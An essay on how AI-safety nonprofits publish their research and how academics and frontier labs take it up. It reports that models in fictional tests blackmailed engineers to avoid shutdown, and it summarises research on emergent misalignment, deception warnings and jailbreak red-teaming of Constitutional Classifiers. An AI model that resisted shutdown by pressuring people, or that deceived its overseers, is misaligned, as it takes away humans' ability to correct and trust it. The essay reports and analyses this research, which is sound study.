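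Corrections are a bigger problem because they often reach only one version. Variengien's weaker score for the circuit is in a comment, while the preprint still gives 87 per cent. Another Forum post, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, reports a test of about nine million sentences made from the original templates and names. GPT-2 failed the task for a significant share of the names, including Lisa, which was not visible in the original average of 99.3 per cent. Similarly, Redwood's team corrected the Forum announcement of its injury filter, but a stronger claim remains in the conference abstract. Authors could reduce the problem with little effort by linking each version to the other and posting a revised preprint when they change their minds.

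The remaining risk is that reviewers don't learn why the authors did the work. Shai ended the Forum post by announcing Simplex, a new AI safety organisation to develop this line of research. In July 2024 Shai used almost the same abstract for a talk called *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*. But the NeurIPS paper contains no argument about safety. On the conference's required checklist, Shai and colleagues answered "not applicable" to a question about positive and negative effects on society, saying the work was theoretical and used toy models.

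That answer is defensible, since the conference accepts in its guidelines that much basic research has no direct path to harmful applications. Leaving out the motive also doesn't affect whether the network represents beliefs as the theory predicts. But without it, reviewers had no reason to examine the step that matters most for safety, from tiny machines with a few states to models that might deceive people. Shai has since called the research programme a bet that could fail at scale. Wang and colleagues did include a sentence in their introduction about researchers who consider interpretability critical for the safe use of advanced AI, and ICLR accepted their paper, so a brief statement of motive need not prevent a paper from being accepted.

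## Is peer review worth its cost to these groups?

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether to publish as academics do, and they often treat three decisions as one: whether to write up a result clearly enough for strangers to follow, whether to post it as a preprint that others can find and cite, and whether to submit it to anonymous reviewers. A group can stop after any of these steps, and many arguments for peer review mainly support the first two.

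### The case for academic publishing

In 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning academic who works on alignment, gave Forum readers a stylised account of conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to submit their work to machine-learning venues. They first answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, then that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy. Krueger thought they were missing out on people with useful expertise whom they had never met. He concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funding might have to depend on "legible outputs". In *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, he says that the two communities don't understand or appreciate each other's perspective.

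David Manheim, who writes for both journals and the Forum, took Krueger's side. He called publication a public good, because the author does the work while most of the benefit goes to other people. Researchers who consider only their own interests will therefore publish too little. He also thought researchers could easily believe they were making progress on work that a reviewer would quickly recognize as incomplete or already done by somebody else.

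The anonymous critics of Redwood made a more detailed case the same year, with four main arguments:

- **Feedback.** The machine-learning community is far larger than the safety community. Much of Redwood's interpretability work resembled academic research, so outsiders could have criticised it usefully.
- **Hiring.** Redwood lacked senior researchers, and papers would have reached people who never read the Forum.
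- **Outside evaluation.** Open Philanthropy knew Redwood's plans through its board and a shared office. Funders without such connections had little to go on, and the critics worried that the connections might bias Open Philanthropy's own judgement.
- **Adoption.** A safety method is no use if AI developers ignore it. Redwood relied partly on personal relationships with staff at AI companies, but the critics pointed out that even senior staff can't always change a company's course. Some of OpenAI's had left to start Anthropic.

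The critics had also heard that some of Redwood's leaders thought other groups' papers contained false claims and worried about adding bad papers of their own. The critics replied that a frank section on limitations would deal with most of this. They didn't think Redwood's research risked speeding up AI capabilities.

None of these four benefits strictly requires peer review. The critics themselves wrote that a project worth doing is usually worth sharing, and that posting a finished write-up as a preprint takes very little extra work.

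### How much a preprint does by itself

Jan Brauner argued for the middle option in August 2022, urging Forum writers to put their more substantial posts on arXiv. A preprint appears in Google Scholar, collects citations and establishes who had an idea first. He thought submitting a post that already looked like a paper could take less than an hour.

One reader, who had summarised evidence for companies and governments as a research consultant, supported him. This reader had almost always excluded work that Google Scholar or a publication repository did not index. Waschke-Wischedag (2023) made a similar argument to the wider effective altruism movement in *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, and thought a preprint was enough to reach most researchers in a field.

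Manheim's own record is more mixed. He helped turn a Forum post about Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it) into a preprint, which other papers cited seven times in its first year and about 50 times after that. Two later preprints had no citations yet. One of them began as a post that took its author perhaps 20 hours to write, and converting it took Manheim and the author up to 150 more. Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and references improved the work, but the time spent on margins and academic style did not.

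arXiv also turns some good work away. In 2022 Neel Nanda submitted a post on how a small network learns arithmetic, first as a printout of the web page and then as a properly typeset document. arXiv rejected both. A later paper from the same project was one of the two that Redwood's critics ranked with the GPT-2 circuit study. Nanda said that Jacob Steinhardt joined only after the core research was finished, and that his help with distilling and writing up the results was very valuable. Nanda therefore got much of the benefit of academic standards from a good adviser, apart from anything the reviewers contributed.

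### The case against review

In reply to Krueger's post, a former neuroscientist called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" and preferred blog comments because everyone can read them. Another researcher who replied had worked on alignment full-time for two years without submitting a paper. He thought aiming for conferences could halve the technical work some people got done. The loss would be larger if doing so also changed which problems they chose. He believed far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had put the same effort into journal articles.

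An EA Forum commenter guessed that a careful post gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort. But researchers can write a paper and link to it from a post, and one specialist's criticism may be more useful than the attention of hundreds of casual readers.

The objection that reviewers rarely know alignment is harder to answer. One Forum user who wanted to start a better review system said that existing venues have few experts on the subject, so their reviewers "complain about things which are distractions". But the user also doubted that feedback from colleagues was a good enough substitute. Researchers probably ask for too little criticism from people who don't share their assumptions, because it is uncomfortable.

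Even so, reviewers found real weaknesses in two prominent pieces of work, Redwood's circuit study and Evans's article for *Nature*. According to *An alignment journal*, the founders' plan for the new Alignment Journal, online work rarely gets deep expert review unless it is very popular. By contrast, 99.7 per cent of submissions to NeurIPS in 2021 had at least three reviews by the time authors saw them. Peer review may therefore help an unknown researcher more than a group like Evans's, which gets plenty of criticism anyway.

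*Against EA community received wisdom* calls peer review at prestigious venues the best institution ever invented for collaborative truth-seeking. But its definition of peer review also covers ideas that were never formally reviewed, if everyone with the expertise to understand them agrees they are correct, as physicists did with general relativity. A Forum argument could in principle meet that standard too, so the claim doesn't settle whether to submit a paper to NeurIPS.

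The main arguments bear on the three decisions roughly like this:

| Argument | Clear write-up | Preprint | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can criticise the work | Essential | Helps them find it | Guarantees a few readers |
| Senior researchers may want to join | Essential | Reaches those who follow the subject | Impresses those who judge by venue |
| Funders can evaluate it | Often enough for experts | Adds a public record | Helps funders who can't judge it themselves |
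| Others can build on it | Essential | Provides most of the benefit | Adds some credibility |
| Publishing takes too long | A modest cost | A small extra cost | A serious objection |
| Reviewers don't know alignment | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | A serious objection |

### How consistent are conference reviewers?

The value of acceptance as a sign of quality depends on whether different reviewers would make the same decision. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compare the results:

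| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row comes from a simple formula. If two committees each accept a paper at random with probability *p*, then

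chance that they disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In 2021 *p* was 22.7 per cent for these papers, which gives 35.1 per cent.

When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, a paper that one accepted had about a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, roughly twice the chance of an average paper. The reviewers were therefore picking up on real differences between papers, but NeurIPS would have rejected about half the accepted papers if it had run the process again.

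Some of this disagreement concerned borderline papers. If a borderline decision counts as agreement with the decision next to it, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent. But in 24 cases the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. NeurIPS also rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. Some reviewers had apparently missed these flaws or thought them less serious.

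Being more selective made the committees' decisions more arbitrary. One committee would have left out almost 89 per cent of the papers that the other chose for a talk or a "spotlight". If ICML chooses its talks in a similar way, its choice of *Emergent Misalignment* for an oral presentation is weak evidence that the paper was better than other accepted ones.

These experiments are a few years old, and they are hard to repeat because they need twice as many reviewers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tries an easier method, simulating pairs of committees to estimate the noise in ICLR's decisions from 2017 to 2025. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per committee, matched the disagreement NeurIPS measured that year.

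Inconsistency in reviewers' decisions matters most to people who treat acceptance as proof of quality, such as an employer or a funder with no expertise in the subject. It matters less for feedback, since two reviewers can reach opposite decisions and both find real mistakes.

Peer review also slows the process. NeurIPS took four months to decide in 2021 and accepted 25.6 per cent of submissions, although the median author had expected a 70 per cent chance. If a decent paper has an even chance each time and the decisions are independent, two attempts would give it a 75 per cent chance of acceptance but could take eight months of reviewing.

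A preprint removes much of the harm from this delay. Other researchers were already extending Evans's work on emergent misalignment while *Nature* was reviewing it. One submission is probably worthwhile for a group that has already written up an experiment, for the reviews and for the academics its staff may meet at the conference. Repeated resubmission is harder to justify. Review helps Apollo much less when its readers need a finding before a company releases a model.

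### More papers and more AI

The pressure on reviewers has grown since those experiments. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Reviewers also use AI. Pangram, which makes software to detect AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that about a fifth of the reviews for the next ICLR were entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but even a much lower figure would weaken the argument that submission guarantees attention from human experts.

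Researchers can also get automated criticism without submitting anything. The Alignment Journal's founders mention a specialised service that produces a report on a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50, and say that people generally consider its reports much better than an ordinary chatbot's. They still plan to pay human reviewers, and think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they also say they hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. If they succeed, the objection about delay will be much weaker for the papers they accept.

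Preprint servers are under similar pressure. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer moderators.

### arXiv's rule on position papers

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Review articles survey earlier research, and position papers argue for a view. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and a workshop's review is generally not enough.

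arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and it described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media. The Decoder reports arXiv's view that the rule was not formally new, because it had never listed these papers among its official content types. Moderators had previously let some through anyway.

The rule doesn't cover papers that report new experiments or theorems, so Redwood, FAR.AI, EleutherAI and Evans's group can still post most of their research immediately. It is a much bigger problem for conceptual writing. Brauner's examples of work that belonged on arXiv included ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge and a long introduction to AI safety by the researcher Richard Ngo. A moderator might now classify either of these, or a new version of Evans's concept paper *Truthful AI*, as a position paper.

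For such essays, arXiv now requires peer review before it will post a preprint, so authors can no longer decide on the two separately. Suitable reviewers are hardest to find for conceptual alignment work. Authors can still get a permanent identifier from another repository, such as Zenodo, or use PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, but machine-learning researchers are less likely to look there.

Alignment groups can get their essays peer reviewed at conferences. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Reviewers judge how well a paper supports its view, whether or not they agree with it. In its first year, ICML's track accepted an alignment essay, "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment", about how AI systems could serve people with different values. But each track runs only once a year, so an essay written to start a discussion may be out of date by the time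 arXiv can accept it.

*The Alignment Journal* could become another route to publication for some of these essays. It requires a preprint but exempts types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't permit. Without this exemption, authors could have been stuck, with arXiv requiring peer review before posting an essay and the journal requiring a preprint before reviewing it.

arXiv has since tightened its rules for everyone. In July 2026 it clarified that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. Some must then submit only peer-reviewed work when they return, typically until arXiv has received three such papers, according to CERN Courier (2026).

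On 1 October arXiv also limited each submitter to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Few alignment groups are likely to reach the limit, since Evans's list of papers averages about one every two months. But rejected submissions count towards the total, so an essay that arXiv rejects as a position paper uses up half of a researcher's monthly allowance. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

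## Who uses the papers afterwards?

Once a paper is public, other researchers can cite it, repeat its experiments or build on its data. An AI company can also change how it trains or monitors its models because of what the paper reports. Such changes matter most for safety, but outsiders rarely see them, so people who study the field mostly count what is public. Every measure leaves something out:

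| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | How many later authors mention the work | Why they mention it, and readers who never write papers |
| Conference acceptances | Which topics authors submit and reviewers approve | Preprints, Forum posts, and whether anyone used the paper |
| Co-authorship | Who works together | Influence between people who never write together |
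| Follow-up studies | Whether others can build on a result and want to | Practical use, and results that are expensive to repeat |
| Changes in lab practice | Direct effects on AI systems | Changes that companies keep private, or would have made anyway |

### What citation counts leave out

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an early attempt to list the field's output, covers work from 2016 to 2020 on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. Its compilers warned that papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on autonomous vehicles, have wider audiences and can dominate citation counts. They recommended starting with the most cited papers and skipping those that weren't really about the subject.

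Rankings of institutions have a similar problem. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety articles. Counting only highly cited articles puts Carnegie Mellon first and brings Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences into the top ten. A nonprofit with ten researchers has little chance of appearing on a list like this, however useful its work is.

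Forum posts are also easy to miss. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used an AI model to build a database of papers, but had not yet found a good way to add LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and related blogs. A database of papers alone would omit Redwood's posts on causal scrubbing.

Even a complete citation count wouldn't show what the citing authors thought of a paper, because a citation counts the same whether they call the result fragile or confirm it.

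### Safety papers at the main conferences

The broadest recent count, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

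| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The compilers then searched the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found such a connection in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 (56 per cent) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve (16 per cent). The number of connected papers grew thirtyfold, but about 85 per cent of the overall increase came from researchers with no connection the search could find.

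The 2019 share is rough because it is based on nine papers. The compilers also estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 or 18 per cent. Most of the growth clearly came from outside the specialist organisations.

The number of safety papers grew fastest in 2024, the first full year of conferences after GPT-4, when it more than tripled. We can't tell from the count whether the overall growth came about because the nonprofits persuaded academics to take up their problems or because academics turned to safety for their own reasons once chatbots became widely used.

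It says more about topics. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Several topics closely associated with the Forum are almost absent:

- **Scheming and deception:** 34 papers
- **Agent foundations**, MIRI's main subject: 27
- **Control**, which means using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and has been Redwood's main interest since 2023: 9
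- **Model organisms**, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it: 5

Together these make up 3.2 per cent of the safety papers. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the classifier assigned each paper only one topic, and a study that detects deception from a model's internal activity could just as well count as interpretability or monitoring. The classifier also used only titles and abstracts, so it could easily miss a paper like Shai's on belief states, which began as alignment research but contains no argument about safety in its NeurIPS version.

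The published summary doesn't give totals for Redwood, FAR.AI, Apollo, EleutherAI or Truthful AI, but none of them can have led more than 42 papers, because the top three were MATS with 48, the academic institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Truthful AI's total is probably too low, because many of Evans's junior collaborators come through fellowship programmes. The compilers credited fellows' papers to those programmes, even if the programme appeared only in the acknowledgements.

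The funding figures are clearer. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

### Who writes with whom

Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science tried a different approach in *What holds AI safety together?*, posted on the Forum in 2026. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and drew a network that linked everyone who had written a paper together. To stop papers with huge author lists from dominating, they weighted each link by

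1 / √(n − 1)

where *n* is the number of authors. Two people who write a paper alone get a link of strength 1, while any two authors of a 17-author paper get a link of only ¼.

More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than a tenth had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the authors who did most to connect otherwise separate parts of the network. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less with others than the leading universities did. The two students compared the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain independent.

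Forum readers questioned the sample. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thought 200 papers was far too few, since fellowship programmes alone list perhaps 400 to 500, many of them missing from the sample. He also suggested that universities looked so central because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students acknowledged that fellows may also put their university on the paper even when a nonprofit programme organised the work.

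Another commenter, josh l, pointed out that the students had chosen papers partly from reading lists, including LessWrong's own list of its best posts. The sample therefore favours work that Forum readers already admire, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how far Forum ideas have spread. The commenter also suggested analysing citations, noting that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is in the sample, has been cited by about 5,000 papers. Thieser replied that they had considered it, but that a citation is much harder to interpret than a shared paper. They were also studying collaboration rather than influence, so their network can't show whether anyone used the results.

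The complaint about reading lists applies less to a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Safety research may have entered the main conferences without mixing much with ethics research, which was already there.

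### A filter much like Redwood's

Redwood's injury filter is a useful test of whether labs use nonprofits' research, because Anthropic later built something similar. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two models that guard a chatbot, one screening what the user types and the other screening the answer as the chatbot writes it. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The two models were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a chatbot to answer almost any forbidden question, in this case about weapons of mass destruction.

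Like Redwood, Anthropic paid people to try to break its system. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed answers to all ten forbidden questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The prototype was also far too strict, refusing about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. Redwood had mostly avoided this problem because its generator could try again after a rejection, whereas a chatbot's user gets a refusal. Anthropic's improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the unguarded model.

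Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the resemblance in their podcast. Shlegeris had asked Ethan Perez, who supervised the first stages of the Anthropic project, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez said it hadn't been very influential. This account is second-hand, but Shlegeris has no obvious motive to play down his own organisation's work. Sharma and colleagues also don't cite the injury paper.

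The researchers cite Redwood's 2023 paper on control and thank Shlegeris and Greenblatt for feedback. Redwood's staff therefore had some influence on the project, though the Redwood paper most similar to it had very little. A citation count would include the control paper but not the feedback.

Individual researchers provide other links too. Tony Wang, the lead author of FAR.AI's first Go paper, also gave feedback, and had co-written an earlier study of classifiers that block questions about bomb-making. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) thanks FAR.AI for attacking versions of a more efficient successor. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on probes for that system, was also the lead author of the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper that EleutherAI supported. Companies may get more from hiring and consulting these researchers than from reading their papers,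 though you would need to know what each person contributed to be sure.

### OpenAI's search for a persona

Truthful AI found that training on insecure code made models broadly harmful, a result known as emergent misalignment. This finding had a much more direct effect on research at frontier labs. Within four months, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced it at OpenAI and studied when the misalignment happens, why, and how to reverse it.

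They first tried other kinds of bad training data, finetuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which is worrying because people checking the data are more likely to miss them.

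One possible objection to the original experiment was that the finetuned model might have picked up a malicious attitude from details of the training answers, if a model instructed to be wrong had written them. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, on its own answers, rewarding the incorrect ones. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less than a written answer, but the model still became misaligned. It sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona.

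To find the cause, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after finetuning:

1. A sparse autoencoder broke the activity down into 2.1 million features.
2. The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on their test questions.
3. They strengthened each of these in the normal model to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Weakening these ten in the misaligned models reduced the problem.
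4. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm or satire. These findings support Evans's guess that narrow training changes the character a chatbot plays. A model probably learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and finetuning on bad answers strengthens the characters most likely to give such answers.

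The team also found two results with practical value. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the usual questions. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code were enough to make the misaligned model behave well again on those questions. Correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the problem had come from code.

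Wang and colleagues proposed using such features as an early-warning system during training, and advised developers to check the data used near the end of training especially carefully. These were recommendations, not a description of OpenAI's existing monitoring. They acknowledged that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and were comparing the model before and after a short round of training.

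The research revealed one previously unknown fault in a model that OpenAI kept for internal tests. The model, a version of GPT-4o without safety training, sometimes suggested suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it. The researchers thought this was probably another case of training affecting a model's behavior more broadly than intended.

OpenAI has continued this line of research. Its paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models, relative to control models, seemed to represent the normal helpful assistant. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1 per cent. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) then tried to make good behaviour spread in the same way. They rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations,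 and the models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's hope that good behaviours are linked.

### Preventing the effect

Anthropic has studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then write insecure code just by following instructions, as it did in the original experiment when users asked for such code for a security class.

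Daniel Tan, a co-author of *Emergent Misalignment*, and others studied the method at the same time. Anthropic credits them with naming it and showing that it can prevent emergent misalignment. Anthropic also notes that it is hard to predict which instruction will work best and that longer training sometimes reduces the benefit. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Evans's group raised the more serious concern that common remedies may only hide the problem.

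Anthropic changed its safety training after its own study of a related problem. The study found that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that when it saw the problem in its Claude 4 models, which were still in training, it became clear that its safety training needed to improve. Apollo had separately warned Anthropic about deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4, so even here it would be hard to work out how much each finding contributed.

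### Follow-ups that disagree

University researchers have used the same result in different ways. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for OpenAI's persona features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. The persona explanation is more convincing now that a team outside OpenAI has found similar features in other companies' models.

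Other studies suggest the effect is less general than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Most models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Betley's group had found early stopping less promising when it followed one open model through training for the *Nature* article. The later study covers more models, so early stopping now looks worth trying, though it may not always work.

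*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. The researchers could make models misaligned with narrow training, but small differences in the training data greatly changed the results. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once. After the researchers made the good and bad examples look more alike, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. OpenAI's quick cure may therefore depend partly on the data its team used, and somebody should check this before a company relies on it.

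At least one paper also tries to build the warning system that OpenAI proposed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits in a model's internal activity during training. The method needs frequent saved copies of the model and careful calibration, and its developers don't yet promise that it will catch hidden triggers or models that recognise tests.

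### Academic and lab uptake by group

Comparing the groups is difficult because they aimed at different readers, but the public evidence looks roughly like this:

| Group | Academic uptake | Uptake at frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | The GPT-2 circuit is a standard test case, and causal scrubbing has entered a wider theory of interpretability | Little for the injury filter; Anthropic cites the control paper and consulted its authors |
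| FAR.AI | ICML accepted the Go attack, and its authors kept testing new defences | Companies use its testers, which is a service more than a use of its papers |
| Apollo Research | A few conference papers on interpretability | Developers include its findings in system cards |
| EleutherAI | Researchers widely use its models and testing tools | OpenAI's persona study used sparse autoencoders and cites the paper EleutherAI supported |
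| Truthful AI | Many follow-ups, including some that dispute how general the effect is | OpenAI extended emergent misalignment, and Anthropic studied a way to prevent it |
| ARC and MIRI | Others have turned some of their problems into experiments | Mostly indirect, for example through Apollo's tests for scheming |

Apollo's papers have the strongest evidence of use by labs but relatively little academic uptake, while the reverse is true of Redwood's circuit paper. Truthful AI did well with both labs and academics, but mainly because of one paper.

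### Would the companies have done it anyway?

A company can use a paper without the paper making much difference. OpenAI's persona study relied on sparse autoencoders and cites both the EleutherAI-supported paper and Anthropic's work on them. Anthropic had developed the method independently, so OpenAI would probably have had it without the EleutherAI-supported paper.

The evidence of influence is stronger for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues credit Betley's group with the discovery, used 44 of the group's questions and repeated its main experiment before trying anything new. OpenAI might eventually have found something similar through the fault in its internal model, but nobody there had noticed that fault until the follow-up. Betley's paper most likely made the research happen sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

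Companies also influenced the nonprofits' work. Betley's group had adapted its insecure-code data from a 2024 dataset by Hubinger and his co-authors. Hubinger had moved from MIRI to Anthropic. The group's result then gave the companies a new problem, so companies and nonprofits both deserve some of the credit.

The same question applies to training people. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most participants in Redwood's 2021 bootcamp now work on AI safety, but he says many of them would have done so without it.

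His question to Perez suggests a cheap way to get better evidence. Funders could ask researchers at frontier labs which outside papers changed what they did, and what they would have done otherwise. Researchers might be too polite about their friends' work, and companies might not let them discuss unreleased models. But funders would learn more about influence from a few dozen honest answers than from another count of papers.
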